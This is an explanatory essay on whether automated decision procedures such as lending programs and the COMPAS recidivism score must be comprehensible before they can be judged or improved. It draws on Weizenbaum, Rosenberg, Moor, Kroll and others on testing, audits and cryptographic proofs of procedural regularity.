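# Comprehensibility as a Condition for Judging and Improving Automated Decision Procedures

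## The claim and what its terms mean

Banks, public agencies, employers and hospitals use automated procedures to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, a job interview or a donor organ. A *decision procedure* is the whole rule by which a machine turns facts about a case into a decision about a person. Programmers may write the rule line by line, or a computer may derive it from records of past cases. Some of these rules are so large or complicated that nobody, including the people who built them, can say how they work. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether that matters. One recurring argument is that nobody can properly check or improve a procedure that nobody understands, so a procedure ought to be comprehensible before anyone uses it.

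A woman applies to her bank for a loan, and a program refuses it based on her income, debts, payment history and a few dozen other facts. When she asks why, the loan officer, who can see only the result, tells her that the computer turned her down. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, discuss a nearly identical reply. They grant that it gives a reason for the refusal, but it explains no more than a parent's "because I said so", since it appeals to authority and gives the applicant no insight into how the result came about.

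The bank has a problem too. Suppose its head of lending suspects that the program rejects many people who would have repaid, or that it counts something against applicants that a bank has no business counting. If nobody at the bank knows how the program gets from the facts to the refusal, where would the head of lending look, and what would there be to change? Set out in steps, the argument runs:

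1. To judge whether a decision procedure is appropriate, someone has to understand it.
2. To improve it, someone has to understand it.
3. Nobody should use on people a procedure that nobody can judge or improve.
4. So anyone who wants to deploy a procedure should first have to make it comprehensible.

"Appropriate" here means accurate, based on acceptable grounds and used for an acceptable purpose. A lending program could predict missed payments very well but on unacceptable grounds, such as the applicant's neighbourhood in a city where neighbourhood closely tracks ethnicity. Another could serve an unacceptable purpose by identifying very accurately the borrowers who will pay the most in late fees.

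Steps 1 and 2 are claims about knowledge, and evidence can count for or against them. For example, a team that reliably repaired a procedure it did not understand would be evidence against step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about what people ought to do, which no experiment can settle alone. Someone could accept steps 1 and 2 but reject steps 3 and 4, for instance because the only alternative to an opaque program is a worse human decision. Someone who rejects steps 1 and 2 could still want comprehensible procedures because applicants deserve reasons, which is the idea behind proposals for a legal right to an explanation. Because of the "or" in step 3, a bank that could establish that its program was sound but had no idea how to improve it would still break the rule. Anyone who finds that too harsh can limit step 3 to "judge", in which case the argument no longer requires step 2.

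Versions of the later steps have appeared in policy documents. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) quotes one for credit, employment, housing, justice and health, where "it would seem inconceivable to accept what cannot be justified". In 2018 the artificial intelligence committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, firmly endorsed something like step 4. *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, quotes the committee as calling it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can generate a full explanation of its decisions. The committee wanted intelligibility "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy", although some of its witnesses had warned that such a rule would hold AI back in critical fields. Its wording does not quite require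 comprehensibility, because a system that prints an explanation beside each decision might satisfy it even if nobody understood the rule behind the decisions.

Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research, disagrees with step 1. A neural network is a model that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* reports Hinton's view that people have no idea how they do many of the things they do, that neural networks have a similar problem, and that regulators should judge algorithms by how they perform. It adds that many drugs are approved although nobody knows exactly how they work. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly recommends that evaluation concentrate on outcomes, because the explanations people want from automated systems are often difficult or impossible to extract.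 The comparison with drugs works for accuracy but not for grounds, because a drug needs no acceptable grounds for curing people, while a lender that refuses the right number of people for the wrong reasons has still done something wrong.

### Comprehensible to whom

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rosenberg (1980) argues that incomprehensibility depends on the context in which someone deals with a system and on the criteria by which that person judges it. It is therefore not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. Rosenberg gives the example of an airline reservation system that is perfectly clear to the clerks who work with it daily but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. The clerks have to know what to type and what will come back, while the analysts have to know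 what else will change when they change one line of the program.

An essay in Eurozine describes a more extreme case. Scotland's largest telescope is over fifty years old, and its operation largely depends on one retired computer scientist who has worked through the historical layers of its technology in his spare time. Records of the modifications are fragmentary and scattered. The telescope is comprehensible to him, but perhaps not to others.

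A procedure is *comprehensible* to a stated person if, with stated time and training, that person can say how it reaches its decisions and predict what it will do in new cases. Both abilities are necessary. An experienced loan officer may predict most refusals without knowing how the program arrives at them, and Besold and Uckelman insist that prediction without knowing why leaves a gap. People can also know how a program reaches its decisions without being able to predict them. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher whom the *Eurozine* essay quotes, pointed out in 1967 that a programming language requires people to be exact about spelling and punctuation, but that this exactness does not give them an exact idea of what their program will do.

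Rosenberg concludes that someone may understand a system well enough to be confident of it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it. Step 2 can therefore require more understanding than step 1, perhaps from a different person. Step 4 is incomplete until it specifies who must understand the system. Requiring the bank's engineers to understand the lending program would impose very different burdens from requiring every applicant to understand it.

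A procedure is *opaque* to people who do not comprehend it, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or complexity. When the cause is secrecy, the lender knows its rule but will not show it, so disclosure would solve the problem. Secrecy gives little support to steps 1 and 2, because insiders can still judge and improve the procedure, although outsiders may have good reason to doubt that they will.

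An organisation can itself be an outsider to the system it deploys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of firms' use of AI that the Bank conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems the firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about security. A bank without that understanding could not answer the refused applicant even if it wanted to. The percentages are rough, because about a hundred firms completed the whole questionnaire and they were describing themselves.

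Lack of training is a different obstacle. The rule is available, but the reader cannot read it, as most people cannot read program code. Teaching the reader helps, and so does hiring someone who can already read it.

Complexity is the hard case because neither disclosing a system nor training people removes it. Taylor describes systems whose workings are unavailable even to their designers, because the ability to decide emerges from the interaction of the code with complex training data. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) likewise holds that an expert with the whole learned model would still find its decision process extremely difficult to interpret. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, went further in a speech, saying that humans cannot predict the outcome of such programming, "however well informed" (Sales 2025). Taken literally, that is too strong, because for many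 programs, anyone with access can find out what will happen to an application by running it. But without running the program, even a well-informed person cannot foresee the result or say what it would have been for a slightly different applicant.

### Written rules and learned ones

Much of this complexity comes from the way people now make decision procedures, and the *Eurozine* essay gives a small example of the change. In 2008 its author wrote a Twitter program that followed its own followers back unless they looked like spammers. The program checked each account for several signs of spam, including links in more than 17 of the last 20 tweets, no replies among those tweets, and words like "free" or "credit" in the description. It added a point for each sign it found, subtracted one for each it didn't, and classed any account with three or more points as spam.

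With machine learning, the programmer still chooses features that might matter, but doesn't decide how much weight each one gets. A computer tries out weights on accounts already known to be spam or not, adjusts them when it gets the answer wrong, and repeats this until the results are good enough. The programmer then tests the finished rule on new accounts. Someone who wrote a rule by hand may be able to explain why the threshold was 17 and not 15, even if only by saying that it seemed about right, but often the only explanation for a learned weight is that it worked on the examples.

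Whether a rule was learned or written by hand does not settle whether people can comprehend it. A computer can learn a short points table from data, and people can then read the table directly because it is the rule in use. Researchers call this an *inherently interpretable model*. Hand-written programs can also be too complex for anyone to understand. Globus, a simulation of the world economy from the 1980s, ran to about ten thousand lines, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could ever properly comprehend it. Still, learning makes it easy to produce rules larger than any team would write by hand. The winning entry in a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations combined more than 800 models. When asked about it for the *Eurozine* essay, Chris Volinsky, a member of the winning team, replied that there was "no way to comprehend that fully".

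### The purpose, the rule and the single decision

Volinsky used "that" to mean the whole combination of models. A person can also understand what a procedure is for, or why it gave one particular result. People have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others more often than one might expect.

Rosenberg was most interested in systems that are incomprehensible in relation to the problem their users believe they are solving. One example in the thesis is computers brought into schools to make up for a shortage of teachers. People may understand how the computers deal with the shortage but not why the pupils are still not learning, because nobody first worked out what was wrong. In lending, the *target variable*, the measured quantity that a model learns to predict, might be a missed payment within twelve months, while the bank cares about whether the loan will turn out well over ten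 years. An engineer could know every weight in such a model without noticing that it predicts something different from what the bank cares about.

Rosenberg also describes Bank of America's computerisation in the late 1960s. The designers found that no organised set of rules governed the bank's work, and that staff had handled many unusual transactions informally, case by case. To automate the work, the designers had to write rules, and these changed the decisions by leaving less room for a client's particular situation. Someone who studied only the finished program would have understood it without learning that the decisions had changed.

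To judge fairness, one needs to know the general rule that connects facts to decisions across all applicants. In Taylor's example, a lender treats a candidate unfairly if it demands a higher salary from them than from another candidate for the same credit, all else being equal. No amount of detail about the first candidate alone would reveal this.

Comprehensibility can also mean knowing why a procedure made a single decision. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know the reason for a particular move. The converse is common in lending. An applicant learns that the bank rejected the application because of two missed payments, which is true and useful, but doesn't learn how the bank treats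 other applicants.

A single decision may have several true explanations. Besold and Uckelman ask why a certain car is red. Possible answers are that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, that red is the owner's favourite colour, and that the dealer had no other colour in stock. Which of these counts as an explanation depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they want to do with the answer. The refused applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, while an auditor wants to know whether the bank would have refused a different person with the same finances. An account that satisfies the applicant may be useless to the auditor, so a demand that a bank "explain its decisions" can require quite different amounts of work.

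### Weizenbaum and Rosenberg

The argument is older than machine learning's present success. Weizenbaum (1972), who taught at MIT and had written the 1960s conversation program ELIZA, made most of it in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, where he applied it to systems that people had written by hand. The article starts with two programs that did not worry him, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for applied mathematics, both of which drew on explicit theories. A user who thought Mathlab had made a mistake was, program errors aside, disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and could check it. Weizenbaum contrasted these programs with the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games in the Pentagon. Teams had built those systems over many years from whatever techniques worked, and most of the original programmers had left by the time they came into use.

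Weizenbaum saw two consequences. People were making decisions by rules and criteria that no one knew explicitly, and those rules had become immune to change, because any substantial alteration by people who lacked a detailed understanding was likely to stop the whole system working. The first consequence threatens people's ability to judge the rules, and the second threatens their ability to improve them. These are early versions of the argument's first two steps. Weizenbaum added that such systems leave no basis for challenging what the machine says. When his father settled matters by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine an author and disagree. He repeated the analysis in a chapter on incomprehensible programs in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), concluding that such systems "can therefore only grow", as quoted in the *Eurozine* essay.

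Rosenberg, whose thesis Weizenbaum supervised, worked out the practical results. Nobody could ensure that many large systems were adequately reliable, and even minor changes to them were difficult. People who depended on a system they could not follow had either to do its work themselves, which was hardly ever an option, or to accept its output uncritically. Rosenberg quotes John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, as saying that no one on a salary can afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in minutes. A few years later, Donald Michie and Rory Johnston responded to the same worry by demanding that designers build machines to suit human understanding.

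Both writers argued from examples and their knowledge of the trade, without measuring anything. Their claim about immunity to change has held up least well. The *Eurozine* essay puts Google's code at roughly two billion lines, far more than anyone could read, yet Google's engineers change it all the time. They understand the part they are changing and test the rest, which suggests that improving a system requires some understanding of it, but that no one has to understand all of it.

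The contrast with Mathlab holds up better today. Rosenberg pointed out that a good theory lets users notice when a program has gone wrong even if they have never seen the code, though fixing it still requires working on the code. Lenders have no theory that good, and no way to check whether a stranger will repay a loan that compares with the agreed methods for checking an integral.

### Impossible, intractable or merely harder

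Steps 1 and 2 could mean that judging or improving a procedure without understanding it is impossible, intractable, or only harder. The argument changes a good deal depending on the reading.

"Impossible" is too strong, at least for finding out what a procedure does. Suppose the lending program takes thirty yes-or-no facts about each applicant and always gives the same answer to the same facts. There are 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, a little over a billion. A computer that tried a million of them each second would produce the complete table of decisions in about eighteen minutes, without anyone having to understand how the program works. People would still have to judge whether those decisions were good.

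If the program used sixty facts, the table would take more than 36,000 years at the same speed. A task is *intractable* when it is possible in principle but needs more time, cases or computation than anyone can supply. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this point in a 1960 article that Weizenbaum quotes. Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually. But they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task, and then their criticism would be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". A bank, for example, might discover the fault in its lending rule only after a decade of refusals.

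Even if the table is large, a few thousand well-chosen applicants whose later payments are known would be enough to estimate how often the program is wrong. A lack of understanding may therefore make it harder, but not intractable, to judge the program's accuracy on ordinary cases. Judging the program is more plausibly intractable for rare combinations of facts, for applicants unlike any in the records, and for the question of whether its grounds are acceptable, where there may be no later event to compare the decision with.

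If understanding a procedure merely saves effort, step 3 no longer applies, since it forbids only procedures that people *cannot* judge or improve. The bank could then weigh comprehensibility against accuracy and cost, as one desirable feature among several. Steps 1 and 2 support requiring comprehensibility before deployment only if, without it, judging or improving the procedure is intractable in some respect that matters to the woman who was refused the loan.

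## Checking from outside, by results and by proof

People constantly judge things they do not understand, usually by how well those things have worked so far. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, based an argument about computers on this habit, and it directly challenges step 1. He argued that how competently a computer makes some kind of decision is an empirical question, and that the main evidence is its *decision record*, the history of its decisions and, where known, their outcomes.

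Moor thought we could judge a computer's competence by its results, as we can with someone who bets on horses. Each horse wins or loses, so after enough bets, preferably in varied situations, anyone can see how good the bettor is. If the bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that they can't explain how. Moor accepted that examining a program's internal workings can be very useful, but thought it was not essential in principle, because good enough performance supports "a justified inductive inference about the computer's competence". We already make this kind of inference about other people without inspecting their brains.

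Moor was partly answering Weizenbaum, who had written that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions but always on bases that no human being should accept. He replied that Weizenbaum had not shown this. A computer never catches a bacterial infection, but it might still be very good at deciding how to treat one.

Moor limited the argument to decisions that people can clearly class as right or wrong, and predicting whether a borrower will repay comes close. He also held that a program that had beaten a checkers champion would still need many games against varied opponents to establish its competence, and that a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs. He wrote that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer at the task.

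Some medical ethicists defend opaque diagnostic software by comparing it to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. These ethicists add that acting on plausible explanations has often harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. The ethicists argue that in a field where theories are this unreliable, careful testing deserves more trust than an explanation does, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it will cause deaths.

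In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. That is a good reason for designers to care about interpretability, but it concerns which systems doctors will accept and doesn't undermine Moor's inference. The medical comparison is weaker when applied to lending, because doctors trust a drug on the basis of controlled trials and lenders rarely have anything like them.

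### How much a clean record establishes

Suppose a procedure has decided *n* independent cases, drawn from the same population as future cases, and someone has checked every decision without finding an error. If the procedure's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher error rate would make an error-free record even less likely. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

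Three thousand cases without an error therefore bound the error rate at 0.1%. This result requires no knowledge of how the procedure works. Real lenders make mistakes, but their records can still be used to estimate the error rate. If 300 of 3,000 decisions were wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 9% and 11%. So Moor is right, and step 1 wrong, about accuracy on ordinary cases.

These figures are averages over all applicants. Take a group that makes up 1% of applicants, such as people who have recently arrived from abroad. Three thousand random cases will include about thirty of them, and thirty cases without an error show only that the group's error rate is likely below about 10%. A program could be wrong about one newcomer in ten and, if it made no other mistakes, still have an overall error rate of 0.1%. To lower the bound for newcomers to 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000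 error-free cases from the group, and finding that many newcomers would take about 300,000 random cases. If the bank already knew to worry about newcomers, it could sample 3,000 of them directly.

A bank can't do this for every possible group. Twenty yes-or-no traits have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Two applicants with the same traits may behave differently, so one case of each combination would not be enough. Collecting 3,000 of each would take more than three billion cases. No bank will ever have that many borrowers, and for most combinations it will have few cases or none.

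Understanding the procedure can greatly reduce this work, because the tester knows which cases to try. If the tester knows that the program adds a fixed number of points for each trait and compares the total with a threshold, and the totals are visible, 21 invented applicants are enough to reconstruct the points table: one with none of the traits, and one with each of the twenty traits on its own. The tester can work out the other million or so totals by addition. Someone who did not know that the program adds points could run the same 21 applicants and learn almost nothing about how the traits act in combination. The bank would still need real borrowers to find out whether the points were any good, but every borrower would help to test the same twenty numbers.

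Software engineers make much the same distinction. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) compares black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, with white-box testing, in which the tester uses the program's structure to choose the cases. If an analyst can establish from the code that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test covers the class. A black-box tester can never be certain about an untried case, even one that differs very slightly from a case already tried. If two similar applicants get different answers, the black-box tester can't tell whether the program has a special rule for one of them or is just very sensitive to small differences.

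Access to the code is not enough by itself. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. The best commercial tools for finding that type of error also missed it.

The 3/*n* bound also fails if a procedure behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, so clean test results did not show what the cars emitted on the road. Kroll and colleagues also describe back doors, hidden modifications that make a program misbehave only when it receives special inputs known to an attacker. Some have gone undetected for years in commercial security products, despite expert review. A tester who picks inputs at random has practically no chance of finding one.

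### What the record leaves out

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant never gets the chance to repay it or miss a payment. If the bank accepts 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 300 of them default, it knows about those 300 mistakes but not how many of the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid. In a controlled drug trial, by contrast, researchers follow both the patients who received the drug and those who didn't.

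A bank can find out whether the people its program would refuse would have repaid by lending to some of them. If it lent to 200 of the 4,000, chosen at random, and waited, it could estimate to within about seven percentage points the share of the whole group who would have repaid. Kroll and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for hiring, where a program that wrongly rates women as weak candidates may never receive the data that would show the error. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply in the online edition of the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, doubts that the remedy would work well outside fields like online advertising. Banks would have to lend to people they expected to default, and judges would have to release randomly selected defendants. Employers would have to be kept from knowing which employees they had hired at random, since knowing might influence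 how they assessed those employees' work.

Kim's more serious objection is that the outcomes may be skewed. If prejudiced supervisors rate the work, or harassment makes it harder for women to do their jobs well, the women hired at random will get poor ratings. The experiment will then seem to confirm that the program was right, and a larger one will seem to confirm it more strongly.

Records also go out of date. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, uses the term *concept drift* for changes in the world that undermine the assumptions behind a system's data. A lending program that has done well for ten years may never have been used in a recession. Some learning systems adjust their own rules after each decision, so part of their record comes from rules they no longer use. The decisions can also change the outcomes. Kroll imagines a lender that has underrated a minority group and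 corrects this by raising the score of everyone in the group. If the new loans go mostly to members who can't afford them, defaults rise and the group ends up worse off.

Kroll's answer is to keep measuring, which is sensible but can be slow. A bank has to wait ten years to find out how a ten-year loan turned out. Someone who knew that the program relied heavily on, say, steady employment in the oil industry could see trouble coming before the losses arrived.

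In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, Thompson (1985) identified a problem with testing systems whose failure would be intolerable, such as one that launches missiles on warning of an attack. Developers can't test these systems by trial and error in the field, so they use simulated cases designed around the *specification*, a statement, fixed in advance, of what the procedure must do. The tests therefore use the same categories as the specification and omit anything important that it omits. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, and neither would a perfect proof that the system meets its specification.

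Thompson gives the thermostat as an example of a system without the problem. People are happy to let one control the heating partly because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters. In 1960, by contrast, the American early-warning radar raised a missile alert because it picked up echoes from the rising moon. The radar was working to specification, but the specification didn't account for the moon. Thompson says the same of the system behind the 1965 power failure on the East Coast of the United States.

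A lending program might have fields for income, debts and missed payments, but none for recording that the bank's own computer failure caused the missed payments. Test cases made up from those fields will never include an applicant in that situation, but some real applicants will be in it, so a record of real decisions can at least show that something has gone wrong, though someone still has to work out what. Thompson thought that people notice such omissions by asking "But what if...?", and he concluded that any system of consequence needed human supervision for the foreseeable future. To ask that question about a lending program, people need to know which facts it uses but not how it combines them, so this kind of check requires some understanding, though much less than full comprehensibility.

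### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial system that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. American courts have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, has kept the formula secret, so COMPAS became a test of how much outsiders can learn about a system from its results.

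Researchers learned quite a lot about COMPAS without needing to see Northpointe's formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Its main finding, as Kroll summarises it, was that COMPAS had wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple formula using only two facts about each defendant did nearly as well.

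Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. Kroll explains that the difference in wrong ratings follows mathematically from different arrest rates in the two groups combined with the requirement that a score mean the same level of risk for everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk go on to reoffend. In the first group 400 people reoffend, and in the second 300. To produce those totals, the score must have rated 500 people as high risk in the first group and 250 in the second. In the first group, 200 of the 600 people who did not reoffend had a high-risk rating, or 33%. In the second it was 100 of 700, or 14%. A high rating means the same 60% risk in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one if they are in the first group. Anyone with the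 record can calculate both facts but can't determine from it which of them should count as unfairness.

ProPublica also concluded that, in the COMPAS formula itself, being African American led to a higher score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) checked this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* by trying to reconstruct part of COMPAS.

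The researchers began with Northpointe's documentation, which describes the underlying score as a weighted sum. Only two of its inputs, current age and age at first arrest, can lower the total. If the documentation is right, the lowest scores at any age should belong to people with no criminal history who have just been arrested for the first time, and a plot of those scores against age should be a straight line. The researchers got a curve instead. For the violent crime score, it fell by about 0.2 points a year up to age 22, but by less than 0.03 points a year after 48.

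ProPublica divided defendants into three broad age bands, which fit this curve poorly, especially for the young. Race and age are correlated in the data, so a mistake about age can make race look more important than it is. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve, adding race to their models barely improved predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

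Rudin and colleagues could not confirm this because only Northpointe had the true formula. They also lacked the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use that also go into the scores. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in the scores. The missing answers might have accounted for the rest, or their data might have been faulty, or officials might have been calculating the scores inconsistently. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. They could not tell whether someone had mistyped an answer, the program had miscalculated, or the formula was meant to give that score. An earlier version of their paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), also warns that the data may omit crimes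 committed outside the county or more than two years after the score.

Typing errors are a real danger with as many inputs as the 137 items on Northpointe's questionnaire. By Rudin and colleagues' breakdown, each of the two scores uses 26 of the items plus two ages, so an error rate of even 1% would put at least one wrong entry into about a quarter of the scores. That is a lot of mistakes for a number that can affect whether someone stays in jail. Rudin and colleagues warn that the same rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's form, which seems too high. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the paper, describes a Mr Rodríguez, who failed to get parole because of an error of this sort.

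The outsiders could have settled most of their open questions with access to the program, even without understanding it. Anyone allowed to run COMPAS on invented defendants could have plotted the age curve in an afternoon by changing only the age. They could also have checked a suspicious score by re-entering the answers. COMPAS did not come from machine learning, and publishing its formula would have settled most of the argument, so the dispute is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

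A complex rule would still have caused difficulties. One of the COMPAS questions asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage, and people might well object to a score that counts poverty against a defendant. Changing that one answer and running the program again shows how much the answer counts if the score is a sum, but if the effect of each answer depends on all the others, the result for one defendant may not hold for the next.

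### Proving which rule was used

Even if a bank published its rule, an applicant could still wonder whether the bank had applied it to her. An employee might have overridden the program, or the bank might have changed the rule after seeing who had applied. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to rule this out, even if the rule itself stays secret. Applied to the bank, it works like this:

1. Before it knows who will apply, the bank puts its rule into software and publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to it. This is a short string of data, computed from the software, that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can deduce the rule from the string, and the bank can't later produce a different rule that matches it.
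2. For each application, the bank makes two more commitments, one to the facts it used and one to the decision it reached.
3. The bank gives the applicant a *zero-knowledge proof* that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the facts in the second, produces the decision in the third. A proof of this kind convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard classroom example, two millionaires use one to find out who is richer, and so who should pay for lunch, without either learning how much the other has.
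4. If the applicant takes the bank to court, the judge can order it to open the envelopes.

If chance affects the decision, the method needs one more precaution. Each year the US State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it, and an official could in principle have rerun the program until a favoured applicant won. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random numbers from a single starting value, the seed. The department could make the seed by combining a number drawn at a public ceremony with one it had committed to earlier, so that neither officials nor applicants could control the result.

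All this establishes that the bank fixed its rule in advance and used the same one for everybody, which Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*. The method works for any program, including a neural network that nobody can follow, although it may require a lot of computation. That counts against step 1, because an applicant can check something important about a procedure that neither she nor the bank understands.

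Proofs can also avoid the sampling problem, because a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property covers all possible inputs, while a tester tries only some of them. Aircraft manufacturers use such proofs for critical software. Alan Turing and Henry Rice showed that no method can decide for every program whether it has a given property, so developers usually have to design the program with the proof in mind. Kroll and colleagues stress that a proof can't rescue a badly designed system afterwards.

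None of this shows that the rule is good. A bank could commit to a rule that turns down everyone who lives on a particular street, apply it faithfully to every applicant, and have every proof check out. Kroll and colleagues say that proving a program meets its specification leaves open whether the specification is correct, lawful or good policy. Their methods can also prove narrower points, for instance that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different. But Kim notes that other facts in a large dataset often stand in for gender or race, so a program that ignores both can still sort people by them.

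The proof also does not check whether the facts are true. If the bank's file wrongly lists two missed payments, the proof will show that the bank correctly applied its rule to a false history. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the visa lottery, where a dishonest operator could add invented entrants and give their winning places to friends.

The visa lottery is also an unusually easy case because Congress has written the rule into law, so an auditor can compare the program with the statute. A bank has no such text for a learned model that is meant to pick out the people who will repay. No proof about a program can establish how applicants will behave over the next ten years, so the bank has to go back to the record of past results.

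### Bias outside the code

Kim's main point in reply is that many causes of discrimination lie outside the program. An employer may have chosen a poor target variable, such as physical strength for a job in which manual dexterity contributes more to productivity, or trained the model on the ratings of biased supervisors. The program can do exactly what its designers intended and still screen out women. Kim concludes that employers have to audit the actual results for each group, though she concedes that an audit alone can't identify exactly how the discrimination arises.

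Kroll and colleagues had doubted, based on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), that employers could lawfully act on such an audit. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because virtually all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. Kim thinks they misread the case. The firefighters were identifiable people who had spent months preparing for an exam the city had announced, whereas an employer that changes its hiring program for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone in particular. She cites later decisions, including one from 2013 in which a federal appeals court rejected a white police officer's complaint about a new promotion exam in Buffalo. If she is right, employers may lawfully correct a program after finding that it produces biased results. The Regulatory Review's *Governing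 Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports her more recent view that anti-discrimination law also needs the support of broader systems for overseeing algorithms.

In a later paper, *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll rejects the idea that any computer system is wholly beyond understanding. He argues that critics who call a system a black box focus too closely on its inner workings. People built the system for a purpose and judged it good enough for that purpose before using it, so outsiders can ask for their reasons. Outsiders can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people. When they can't do these things, it is usually because those who control the system have the power to refuse. If the owners have no good reasons for their judgment, Kroll calls that malpractice.

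He would therefore ask a bank for the history of its program's design instead of an explanation of each refusal. That history should show who decided what the program had to do, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how the bank knows that the program meets its requirements in practice. Engineers in safety-critical industries already collect such evidence in assurance cases, which are documents meant to convince a sceptical expert. Many of the British financial firms that told the Bank of England they relied on their suppliers' assurances would probably find it hard to provide this evidence.

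Kroll's questions are good, but a bank could answer all of them even if no one who works there could understand its program. Kroll largely accepts this. He thinks careful validation matters much more than a detailed account of the mechanism.

One of Kroll's own examples shows why that may not be enough. A lending model could learn that well-dressed people are more likely to repay, since clothing correlates with income. Kroll says that a critical evaluation should reject such a model, because wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy. But the decision record would look fine, at least until applicants found out and dressed better to get loans. The design history might look fine too, if the bank had given the model video interviews and let it find whatever predicted repayment. Someone would have to discover that the model was using clothes before anyone could object to it.

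## Judging decisions that have no agreed right answer

Moor applied his argument from results only to decisions that someone can mark as right or wrong. Many decisions about people cannot be marked this way, and for these he relied on a different kind of evidence.

### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor distinguished two ways to judge how well someone decides, by the record of past decisions and by the justifications offered for them. Which matters more depends on the standard. Under a *clear standard*, each decision or series of decisions is plainly correct or incorrect. Betting on horses has a clear standard, so good reasons count for little if a bettor keeps losing. Justifications become important under such a standard only if the record is missing or people have reason to distrust it.

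Under a *fuzzy standard*, at least some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. Moor's examples include choosing a career and grading. It may be impossible to count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, but a colleague can read the professor's reasons for particular grades and judge whether they are good. As the standard gets fuzzier, a record of past decisions can establish less and the justifications matter more.

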